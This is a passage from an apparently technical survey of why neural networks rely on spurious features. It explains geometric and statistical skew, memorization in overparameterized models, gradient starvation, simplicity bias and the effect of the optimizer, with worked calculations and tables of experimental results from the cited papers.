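This makes failures on real data harder to explain. To rule out the obvious causes, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks in which the core feature determines the label perfectly and keeps the same distribution at test time. The spurious feature takes two values, is unrelated to the core feature once the label is known, and occupies a separate input. A classifier can therefore predict well without the spurious feature, yet maximum-margin classifiers failed on such a task. Nagarajan and colleagues represented images of handwritten digits by a large set of random features,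 attached a two-valued "background colour" to each image, and reversed the relation between colour and label at test time. Test accuracy was lower when the relation had been stronger in training.

What the four symmetric points lack is variation in the core feature. Suppose that positive majority examples are at (0.5, 1) and positive minority examples are at (2, −1), again with mirror images for the negative class. In this dataset, the core feature is weak in the majority and strong in the minority. A classifier that uses the core feature alone needs 0.5w₁ ≥ 1, so its smallest weights are (2, 0), with norm 2 and margin 0.5. A classifier that can use both features has to satisfy

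$$0.5w_1 + w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 2w_1 - w_2 \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that do this are (0.8, 0.6), with norm 1. The margin doubles to 1, and the classifier still gets every training example right, including the minority.

The spurious feature now supplies 0.6 of the majority's output of 1. It subtracts 0.6 from the minority's output, but their core feature contributes 1.6, which leaves 1. If a majority example's spurious feature flips at test time, its core feature contributes only 0.4, so the output becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier with the narrower margin would have given the same example an output of 1.

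The scale of the spurious feature matters less here than it did in the two-feature model of the previous section. If the feature takes the values *s* and −*s*, its contribution stays at 0.6 for every *s* above about 0.61, because the minority examples prevent it from rising further. For smaller *s*, the contribution shrinks, and once *s* is under 0.5, flipping the feature's sign no longer changes the predicted label.

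The imbalance in the example was put in by hand, but Nagarajan and colleagues argue that in real data it comes from the sizes of the groups. They found that separating more images by a fixed margin requires larger weights. They do not explain why, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. In Waterbirds, for example, the hardest of 3,498 landbirds over land is probably harder to recognize than the hardest of 184 landbirds over water.

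Let w_all be the smallest weights on the core features that classify the whole training set with outputs of at least 1, and w_min the smallest that do so for the minority examples alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their norms a geometric skew. For a spurious feature with values 1 and −1, they proved bounds on its weight in the maximum-margin classifier:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}$$

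The spurious weight has to be near 1 or higher when the minority is small (*r* close to 0), and near 0 when the groups are similar in size (*r* close to 1). Flipping the spurious feature lowers an output of 1 by twice the spurious weight, so examples on the margin are misclassified once that weight exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees this for *r* below 1/16.

These bounds are loose, and they leave out small correction terms from the full theorem. In the worked example, *r* is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the bounds place the spurious weight between 0 and 3, while its actual value is 0.6. Nagarajan and colleagues present the bounds as a description of the trend, not as numerical estimates.

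The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues informally extended the reasoning to networks. As a proxy for the norm, they measured how far the weights moved from their initial values before the network fit the data. This distance also grew with the number of examples. The growth levelled off in a ResNet trained with Adam and a decaying learning rate, but returned under plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed rate.

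They then trained ResNets on three altered image datasets:

| Change to the images | At test time | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A line whose colour indicates the class in half the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes | The relation between colour and class changes | At least about 10% |
| A line in one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class | The line is brighter | At least about 27% |
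| A blue tint on 99.9% of cat and dog photographs and a green tint on the rest, whatever the animal | Every image is greenish | At least about 20% |

In the last two datasets, the altered property was unrelated to the label. For the cats and dogs, Nagarajan and colleagues traced the failure to the difference between the blue and green channels. Subtracting green from blue in a bluish photograph leaves a copy of the picture at about 90% of its original strength, while in a greenish one it leaves the negative of that copy. A detector that classifies the animal by this difference works on all but about 20 of the training images, but gives the opposite answer on greenish ones. The failure shrank when 10% of the training images were greenish.

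They ran a control for the line in one channel. That channel also held a faint copy of the photograph, which the network could use to widen its margin. When they erased the copy and left only the line, making the line brighter no longer affected accuracy, which supports their account of that case. The other two results fit the geometric explanation but do not establish it, because networks trained by gradient descent are also subject to a second effect unrelated to geometry.

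### Statistical skew

On the four symmetric points, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent only reaches that classifier in the limit. Nagarajan and colleagues calculated what happens before then. Let *a* be the weight on the core feature, *b* the weight on the spurious feature and *p* the share of majority examples. The exponential loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

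With very small steps, the two sums a + b and a − b evolve separately:

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-(a+b)}, \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

Starting from zero, these equations give a + b = ln(1 + 2pt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1−p)t). Half the difference between them is the spurious weight:

$$b(t) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t} \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

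Half their sum is the core weight, which grows like ln *t*. The spurious weight therefore rises to a fixed value and stays there, while the core weight slowly outgrows it. With *p* = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the fixed value is 1.47:

| Training time *t* | Core weight *a* | Spurious weight *b* | Ratio *b*/*a* | Margin (best possible is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
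| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

At the start, every example's gradient has the same magnitude. The gradients for the core weight all point the same way, while those for the spurious weight add up to p − (1 − p), or 0.9, so the spurious weight starts out growing almost as fast as the core weight. It stops growing when the gradients from the few minority examples, which have higher losses, balance those from the many majority examples. By then the gradients are small and still shrinking. In this model, later updates reduce the spurious weight's share of the total but never remove it.

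Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew because it depends on how many examples each group has, not where they lie. They proved that it happens in any easy-to-learn task with no geometric skew. The ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's falls like 1/ln *t*, multiplied by a factor that grows with *p* and is zero when the two groups are equal in size.

On the four points, the skew narrows the margin but causes no errors. The core weight exceeds the spurious weight at all times after the start, so the model classifies the minority examples correctly. Flipping the spurious feature of a majority example only turns it into a minority example, which the model also classifies correctly. The model does misclassify minority examples if the spurious feature grows enough at test time, to more than 2.7 times its training size at *t* = 100 or more than 5.7 times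 at *t* = 10,000. In Waterbirds, this would correspond to a background much more lake-like than any in training.

To isolate this effect in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues kept the geometry fixed. They took a set of images and made copies in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and others in which it did not, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new positions, so the maximum-margin classifier does not change. After training on the duplicated set, a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 were both more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature's size and correlation. The counts alone can therefore increase a network's reliance on a spurious feature, though this experiment does not show how much of the failure on ordinary data is due to them.

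### Larger networks and memorized minorities

Reweighting corrects for unequal counts by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data. On the four symmetric points, this has the same effect as setting *p* to 0.5, and the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training. But because reweighting does not move any examples, gradient descent still converges to the same maximum-margin classifier if the model can separate the training data, and any geometric skew remains.

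Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that reweighting worked much better in small models than in overparameterized ones, which have more than enough weights to fit every training example. They trained ResNets of different widths on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is whether the person is blond and the spurious feature is gender. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a linear classifier on one to 10,000 random combinations of its features.

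| Reweighted model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with model size, with or without reweighting. Increasing model size hurt the worst group only with reweighting, because without it small models also did badly on that group.

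A small model cannot fit every training example, so when reweighting increases the loss from errors on the minority, it has to use features that work for both groups. A large model can fit the minority examples one at a time. Sagawa and colleagues studied this in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of random noise inputs. With enough noise inputs, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular and have nearly the same squared length, σ². Adding a multiple α of one example's noise vector to the weights changes the output on that example by ασ² and leaves other outputs almost unchanged. To change the output by *c*, α has to be c/σ², which adds c²/σ² to the squared norm of the weights. Each memorized example therefore adds about the same amount to the squared norm, so favoring small weights means favoring solutions that memorize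 few examples.

A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority, while a model that uses the core feature has to memorize every example on which that feature is too noisy. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the squared norm the core-feature model needs grows with the size of the whole training set. As a rough illustration, the scenery rule in Waterbirds gets 5% of the training images wrong. If every exception took the same amount of memorization, a rule based on the bird would need more memorization than the scenery rule if it got more than 5% wrong.

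Their main theorem applies this argument to an extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the core feature has at least as much noise as signal. With enough noise inputs, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group. A reweighted classifier is wrong on less than a quarter of that group when there are no noise inputs, exactly one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, the spurious feature is noiseless and the training set is very large.

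Less extreme simulations gave a similar result. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for large ones. Larger size increased this error only when the minority was small and the spurious feature was informative. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, or replaced the spurious features with noise, large models did better than small ones on the worst group too.

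The core feature is noisy in the account of Sagawa and colleagues, whereas in that of Nagarajan and colleagues it determines the label perfectly. In the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, the best predictor for the training source would also use the spurious feature, so part of the failure is what D'Amour and colleagues call structural. But in both accounts, a model can achieve the same margin with a smaller norm by relying on the spurious feature and fitting the minority separately than by classifying every example by the core feature.

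If memorization is the cause, removing majority examples should help where reweighting does not, because a network that relies on the core feature then has fewer examples to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by discarding examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all the data, and its average error was about the same. This is good evidence for the memorization explanation, because the maximum-margin theorem predicts this difference between the two remedies. It does not show that larger networks are less robust in general, and Sagawa and colleagues cite other work in which size improved robustness to other kinds of shift.

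### Large learning rates

The maximum-margin theorem assumes small steps, and in the four-point calculation the learning rate only affects how fast training moves along a fixed path. In deep networks, the learning rate also affects which features the network learns to use. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several architectures with different optimizers and found that large learning rates consistently reduced reliance on spurious features.

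One of their datasets, Double MNIST, puts two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches it in 97.5% of the training images. On test images in which the right digit did not predict the label, networks trained with higher learning rates were more accurate. Barsbey and colleagues also estimated how much each pixel contributed to the predictions, and found that these networks relied more on the dim core digit and less on the bright spurious one. Higher learning rates also helped on CelebA, Waterbirds, and other artificial datasets in which the spurious feature was the colour of a digit or the type of corruption applied to a photograph. The same networks lost less accuracy when units were removed, which made them easier to compress.

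Barsbey and colleagues link the effect to confident mistakes on minority examples. These mistakes could matter because the logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^(yf)). This factor is 0.993 for an output of 5 in the wrong direction and 0.007 for an output of 5 in the right one, so it is about 150 times as large for a confidently misclassified minority example as for a confidently correct majority example. Large steps can make a network confident early, while it still relies on the spurious feature, and its mistakes on the minority then strongly influence the next updates.

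This mechanism needs minority examples. All the main datasets contained them, and in the artificial datasets they made up between 2.5% and 10% of the training data. If the spurious feature predicted every training label correctly, relying on it would produce no confident mistakes to learn from. The results therefore do not show that large learning rates favour core features when the training data do not distinguish them from spurious ones.

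### Estimating implicit regularization

For most networks, nobody has derived the implicit bias. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose measuring it instead. They start from trained weights θ̂ and assume that these minimize the training loss L plus some unknown penalty R, although no such penalty was part of training. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

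$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) = -\nabla L(\hat\theta)$$

The researcher can compute the right-hand side. They propose a family of penalties, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ unknown, and choose the one whose gradient best matches the right-hand side.

In the one-example model of the first section, suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and stops early at (0.9, 0.9), where the output is 1.8 and the label is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, −∇L is (0.2, 0.2) at that point. The penalty's gradient, λ(0.9, 0.9), balances this when λ is about 0.22. Training to convergence with weight decay of that strength also ends at (0.9, 0.9), so stopping early has the same effect as weight decay here.

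Rudoler and colleagues recovered known penalties in this way, as well as the squared penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They then applied the method to dropout, which switches off random units during training, and estimated its L2 effects in deep nonlinear networks, where they are hard to derive. When there is no theory to compare with, they suggest removing the component in question, retraining with the estimated penalty in its place, and checking whether the network ends up with the same weights.

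The method misses implicit bias when a model fits its training data exactly. If the run above continues to (1, 1), the loss gradient and the estimated penalty are both zero there, even though implicit bias is why the run ends at (1, 1) rather than (2, 0). Rudoler and colleagues also describe a version based on differences between each update and the loss gradient, but plain gradient descent produces no such differences.

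With the logistic loss, the gradient never reaches zero, and the preference for a wide margin is detectable in it. On the four symmetric points with *p* = 0.95, at *t* = 10,000, the best-fitting squared penalty accounts for 97% of the squared length of the gradient, although its λ is only about 0.00001.

Rudoler and colleagues point out that a close match of this kind does not prove that the penalty is the right one. Two candidate penalties with similar gradients are also hard to tell apart. Even knowing the correct penalty on the weights would not tell us which feature a network uses. In the two-feature model of the previous section, the same squared penalty favoured the spurious feature when that feature had scale 3, and the core feature when the spurious feature's scale was reduced to 1/3.

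## Simple and quickly learned features

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simpler of two predictive features. One feature may predict the label through a single threshold, while another needs a boundary with several bends. Changing a feature's units changes how large a weight the network needs, but not how complicated a rule it has to learn. Researchers measure simplicity in several ways, which can give different results for the same function.

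### Measures of simplicity

One measure of simplicity counts the straight pieces in the decision boundary, so a single cut is the simplest possible rule. Another is frequency, or how quickly the output changes with the input. For binary inputs, a convenient version is how often flipping one random bit changes the label. A third measure counts the input directions (weighted sums of the inputs) on which a function depends. Finally, we can draw a network's weights at random many times and record the fraction of draws that produce a given function, which estimates the function's share of parameter space. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) and Mingard and colleagues (2025) use this last measure and argue that functions with short descriptions tend to have large shares.

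Parity shows how much the measures can differ. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The table compares parity with two other rules on strings of eleven bits.

| Rule | Straight cuts | Chance that flipping a random bit changes the label | Directions used | Bits used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the bits | 1 | 25% | 1 | 11 |
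| Parity of the bits | 11, along the number of ones | 100% | 1 | 11 |

All three rules take a few words to describe. Parity depends only on the number of ones, which is a single sum of the input bits, so it is as simple as copying a bit when complexity is measured by the number of input directions a function depends on. When complexity is measured by frequency, no function is more complex than parity, because changing any single bit always changes the answer.

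A function with a short description doesn't necessarily occupy a large share of a network's parameter space, as parity shows in a very small network. Suppose a single unit receives two bits, coded as 1 and −1, and returns the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with w₁, w₂ and b drawn from the same normal distribution. Each of the six functions that depend on at most one bit has a share of 10.8%, and each of the eight functions like "and" and "or" has a share of 4.4%. The parity of two bits, usually called XOR, has a share of zero because no straight line separates its two classes. Larger networks can compute XOR, so its share in them is above zero.

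These measures describe finished functions, but networks also learn functions in a certain order during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks that start from small weights and train with very small steps. They proved that early in training the hidden units cluster around a few directions that don't depend on the number of units, so a wider network doesn't learn a wider range of features at this stage.

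*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes 2019 experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which networks first made predictions much like those of the best linear rule, then improved on it by adding more complex features. But if a simple feature already fits the data, training may not add the complex ones, and simplicity bias may then persist instead of being only a stage.

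### Slab datasets

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Their linear feature has values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one piece is enough. Their "slab" features have values in separate bands that alternate between the classes. A feature with five slabs needs four pieces, and one with seven needs six.

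Each example in the main dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Every feature predicts the label perfectly, so the data don't determine which ones a classifier should use. A classifier that combined all fifty would have a much wider margin than one that used only the linear feature. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input coordinate.

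To find out which features a trained network used, they ran a randomization test:

1. Choose a set of features, and replace their values in each test example with values drawn without regard to its label. Leave the other features alone.
2. Measure how well the network still separates the classes. If its score falls to chance, it depends on the chosen features.
3. Repeat the test with all the other features randomized instead. If the score and the distribution of outputs stay the same, the network ignores them.

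When Shah and colleagues randomized the linear feature, the ranking score of every network fell to 0.5, which is chance. When they randomized all 49 slab features, the score stayed at 1.0 and the distribution of the raw outputs barely changed. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units when 249 slab features accompanied the linear one. Lack of capacity or data can't explain the result, because the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy from the slab features once the linear feature was removed. L2 regularization, dropout and different optimizers did not change the result.

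They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In the theorem's dataset, one input is a linear feature with values 1 and −1, another is a three-slab feature with values −1, 0 and 1, and the rest are noise. They train only the first layer, using a loss under which an example stops affecting the weights once it is classified correctly by a fixed margin. With *d* inputs and at least on the order of *d*² examples, the weights on the linear feature become about √*d* times as large as those on the slab feature, ignoring logarithmic factors. The slab weights hardly change from their starting values, and the error on new examples from the same distribution approaches zero as *d* grows.

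The network learns the linear feature before the slab feature because their gradients differ from the first step. Suppose one class has the slab value 0 and the other has −1 and 1 equally often. Every example pushes the linear feature's weight in the same direction, while the pushes on a slab weight from −1 and 1 cancel unless the unit already responds more to one side than the other. With small random weights and many noise inputs, this asymmetry is slight, so the slab weights receive almost no gradient at first. The network uses the linear feature to eliminate the loss before they can grow.

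Gradient descent can settle for a narrow margin despite the results of the previous section, because the theorem for nonlinear networks guarantees only convergence to a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that, in a similar two-class problem, a straight boundary and a bent one can both satisfy them. The late-training theory therefore allows either boundary, and early training can determine which one the network reaches.

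### Digits, vehicles and a feature worth 95%

Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these pairs. All four used only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, so a zero above a truck got the same confident answer as a zero above a car. One of the networks reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

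This experiment is closer to practice but less exact. Nobody counted the linear pieces that each half requires. The digits also have high contrast and a regular position, so part of the preference could come from signal strength, which is enough to produce a preference in some of the models discussed in the previous sections. Simplicity is the better explanation for the slab data, where the geometry is explicit.

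In the examples so far, the simple feature is as predictive as the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature less predictive by adding noise to it. For 10% of the data points, its value fell between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 95% accurate. Each of the other features had seven slabs and still predicted the label perfectly.

The networks relied only on the linear feature. They had one or two hidden layers with 100 to 300 units each, and their accuracy on new examples was between 94.0% and 94.9%. When Shah and colleagues randomized the linear feature, accuracy fell to about 50%. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, although networks of the same sizes reached 100% when trained on the slab features alone. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had also fitted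 most of the noisy examples, but in a way that did not generalize. This resembles the memorized exceptions in Waterbirds, except that here accuracy suffers in distribution too.

Ensembling and adversarial training did little to fix this. An ensemble of independently trained networks still ignored the slab features, because all its members had learned the same rule. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs also ignored the slab features.

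These results explain failures on natural data only if spurious features are usually the simple ones, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. This seems plausible in Waterbirds, because water and forest differ in colour and texture over most of the image. But whether it holds depends on the dataset, so it has to be checked for each one. Where the core feature is the simple one, the same bias towards simple features protects the network from complicated patterns that hold only in training.

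### Gradient starvation

A network can ignore a useful feature even when it could easily learn that feature in isolation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named one cause of this "gradient starvation", in which a common feature slows the learning of a rare one.

Suppose that every example of a class contains a common feature and only 10% contain a rare one as well, both with value 1. Let *u* be the weight on the common feature and *v* the weight on the rare one. Under the exponential loss, with very small steps, they grow as

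$$\frac{du}{dt} = 0.9\,e^{-u} + 0.1\,e^{-(u+v)}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 0.1\,e^{-(u+v)}$$

The factor e^(−u) in the second equation causes the starvation. As the common feature's weight *u* grows, the examples that contain the rare feature become easy to classify, so their gradients shrink even if the network hasn't learned the rare feature. Starting from zero, the rare feature's weight *v* reaches only 0.41 by the time *u* reaches 5. Without the common feature, *v* would have reached about 2.8 in the same training time.

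*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea from common features to strong ones. Under the logistic loss, once a strong feature has raised the output on an example from 0 to 5, that example's gradient is about 75 times smaller, so its other features get much less training signal.

The paper approximates a very wide network by a model that is linear in its weights, and breaks what the model learns into separate features, each with a strength. It defines feature 1 as starving feature 2 if raising the strength of feature 1 lowers the trained model's response to feature 2. The main theorem covers two features that partly share examples, and shows that the stronger one starves the weaker.

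This shortage can persist after training ends. Suppose we train on one example with label 1, using logistic loss and a penalty of (0.01/2)‖w‖². A single feature of strength 1 contributes 3.36 to the output at the minimum of the penalized loss. If we add another feature of strength 1, the first feature's contribution falls to 1.96. If the added feature has strength 3 instead, it falls to 0.52. As in the earlier two-feature model, the penalty favours the feature with the larger scale.

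The theorem includes weight decay, and in the paper's experiment weight decay did not stop a network from relying on a single simple feature. The experiment used a two-dimensional dataset in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, just enough for a straight line to separate them. With this gap, the network learned to separate the classes using the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, Adam, and changes of architecture or coordinates all failed to restore the curved boundary.

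Penalizing the network's outputs instead of its weights did restore it. This penalty stops a strong feature from making the network very confident, which leaves some gradient for learning the others. In the linear approximation, it removes the interaction between features. The result supports the proposed mechanism, though the penalty only makes the network use more features. *Gradient Starvation* notes that starvation can even help when training and test data share the same dominant feature, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting.

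### A core rule that needs two bits

The linear approximation treats features as fixed in advance, but a real network has to construct them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where this matters. Each input has *d* bits, each either 1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two bits, so neither bit alone carries any information about it. The third bit, x₃, is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a fraction *q* < 1/2 of examples. The remaining bits are noise.

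The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Both layers train on the logistic loss with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot rely on memorizing examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked the part of each unit's weights that points along the spurious bit and the part that helps compute XOR.

In a very short opening phase, each unit's spurious weight takes the same sign as its output weight, so every unit pushes the output toward x₃. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow by a similar factor at each step, but the fixed push that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, much like that of the slab weights in the theorem of Shah and colleagues. Soon the network predicts x₃ on almost every input. Up to this point, the network has learned the spurious feature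 faster than the core one, but the spurious feature has not slowed the learning of the core one.

Suppression begins in the longer phase that follows, and it has two causes. First, the network's outputs on majority examples are now large and have the correct sign, so these examples produce small gradients, as in gradient starvation. Second, once a unit's weight on the spurious bit x₃ is much larger than its other weights, the unit is on for one value of x₃ and off for the other, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. Training then can't make the unit compute XOR, because x₁ and x₂ affect its output only through a weighted sum, and neither bit alone is correlated with the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that both effects strengthen exponentially with the square of the spurious weight.

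Their main theorem is that, as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority at about the point in training when the same network would have learned XOR if there had been no shortcut. The proof requires *q* to be much smaller than 1/ln *d*, so the minority has to become vanishingly rare as *d* grows.

The outcome can change when the minority is larger. As in the four-point model of the previous section, the spurious weights stop growing when the gradients from the two groups balance, here at an average majority output of about ln((1−*q*)/*q*). In simulations with a large enough minority, the spurious weights overshot this balance and then shrank. Several units learned XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It never fully lost the shortcut, which other units still carried.

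LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived how long the XOR weight takes to overtake the spurious weight in a simplified model of a single unit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes about five times as long with a 1% minority as with a 10% minority, and about 32 times as long with a 0.1% minority. With no minority, it never overtakes the spurious weight. These ratios are only a rough guide, because in one simulation of a ten-unit network with *q* = 0.1, the XOR weights stayed suppressed throughout the run.

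Several of these results match earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024). There too, the easier the spurious feature was, the more it delayed learning of the core feature. The spurious feature also remained after the network had learned the core one, and different parts of the network encoded the two. The analysis leaves out memorization, which matters in practice. With a fixed training set, a network can also remove the loss on minority examples by memorizing them, and it then loses the gradients that would have taught it XOR.

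### Adam and SGD

Most of these results concern gradient descent or SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that the preference for simple features depends on the optimizer and is not a property of neural networks in general, because Adam learns a richer set of features.

They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network on data with three round clusters. In one of their examples, the negative class is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the positive class has two clusters, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent, because a point far above or below the horizontal axis is probably positive. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every hidden unit's weight vector ends up pointing left or right, so the learned boundary is a vertical line.

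The main proof for Adam uses a version without running averages, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Units that push the output toward the positive class then end up pointing diagonally, half of them up and half down, and the boundary is bent. The result differs from gradient descent's because this version of Adam ignores the size of the gradient. If a unit's gradient is ten times larger horizontally than vertically, gradient descent moves it ten times as far horizontally, while this version of Adam moves it equally far in both directions. A feature with a small but consistent gradient can therefore be learned as quickly as one with a large gradient.

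The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. Under a linear loss, an example's gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, so gradient starvation cannot occur. In this setting, gradient descent's preference for the straight line must therefore come from the unequal gradients alone. Vasudeva and colleagues proved a similar but weaker result for Adam with long running averages, on data without noise. In their simulations on the clusters, the bent boundary raised test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

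The differences were larger on some datasets with spurious features. Vasudeva and colleagues report that Adam did better on six benchmarks, and their experiments cover seven datasets. The ± values give the spread over repeated runs.

| Dataset | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Accuracy after the colours swap | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a vehicle | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8 ± 0.4% | 14.2 ± 3.2% |
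| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Worst-group accuracy | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic) | Worst-group accuracy | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |
| Boolean features | Test accuracy | 89.6 ± 1.9% | 97.9 ± 0.7% |

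The coloured patches are the most direct test of a preference because the data are fully ambiguous. In training, zeros always had a red patch, and ones and twos always had a green one. The colours were swapped at test time. The network trained with SGD agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, and the one trained with Adam agreed on 84%. There were no minority examples to correct either network, so the optimizer must have changed what the network learned.

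In the images of digits above vehicles, the digit matched the label in 95% of the training set, while the vehicle always matched it. Adam's worst-group accuracy of 14.2% was clearly better than SGD's but still very low. When the digit matched in 99% of the images, worst-group accuracy was at most 0.2% with either optimizer. Adam's networks had still learned more about the vehicles, although their predictions relied mostly on the digits. When Vasudeva and colleagues refitted only the last layer on data with equally sized groups, worst-group accuracy in the 99% case rose to 71.4% for Adam and 60.4% for SGD.

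On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between Adam and SGD are smaller than the spread across Adam's runs. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried several settings for Adam on these two datasets but took the SGD settings from earlier work, which could account for a gap of this size. The gaps on the two text datasets are too large to explain this way, but they aren't both specific to spurious features. On CivilComments, SGD's accuracy averaged over the groups was also almost 11 points lower, so it had learned the task less well overall. MultiNLI is better evidence about spurious features, because average accuracy differed by less than two points while accuracy on the worst group differed by almost 13.

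In Qiu and colleagues' Boolean task, the label depends on eight bits, and another, spurious bit matches the label 90% of the time. Models trained with either optimizer learned to use the spurious bit early. Those trained with SGD kept relying on it while slowly learning part of the core rule, whereas those trained with Adam soon relied on it less. The size of Adam's advantage depended on the starting weights. With a different standard initialization, SGD reached 95.6% and Adam 97.3%, a difference smaller than the spread of the SGD runs.

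These results seem to conflict with *Gradient Starvation*, where switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary between the crescents, and with the slab datasets, where the bias persisted across optimizers. The experiments differ in their data, starting weights and settings, and they have not been compared under common conditions that would show which difference matters. Together they suggest that Adam can weaken the preference for simple features but does not reliably remove it.

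A model can use more features and still rely mostly on a spurious one. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear models on separable data, Adam is biased toward the solution whose largest weight is smallest. In the earlier two-feature model with a spurious feature of scale 3, this is also the solution under the idealized AdamW penalty, and the spurious feature still supplies three quarters of the output. Vasudeva and colleagues also say that richer features are not always desirable, and that simpler ones can give better accuracy in distribution.

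Large language models usually train with AdamW, and Vasudeva and colleagues leave its effect on rich and simple features to future work. Their Adam runs used little weight decay, at most 0.0001 on the image benchmarks and none on the text benchmarks, while language models usually use 0.1. A simple calculation suggests that decoupled decay could preserve Adam's even treatment of features. If each step moves a weight by η in a constant direction and also shrinks it by a fraction ηλ, the weight settles at a size of 1/λ, however small its gradient was. But gradients in real training change direction from batch to batch, and a weight with a less consistent gradient settles at a smaller size. A complex core feature that appears in only some examples might well have such gradients, and strong decay could then remove part of Adam's benefit.

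## What the architecture makes easy

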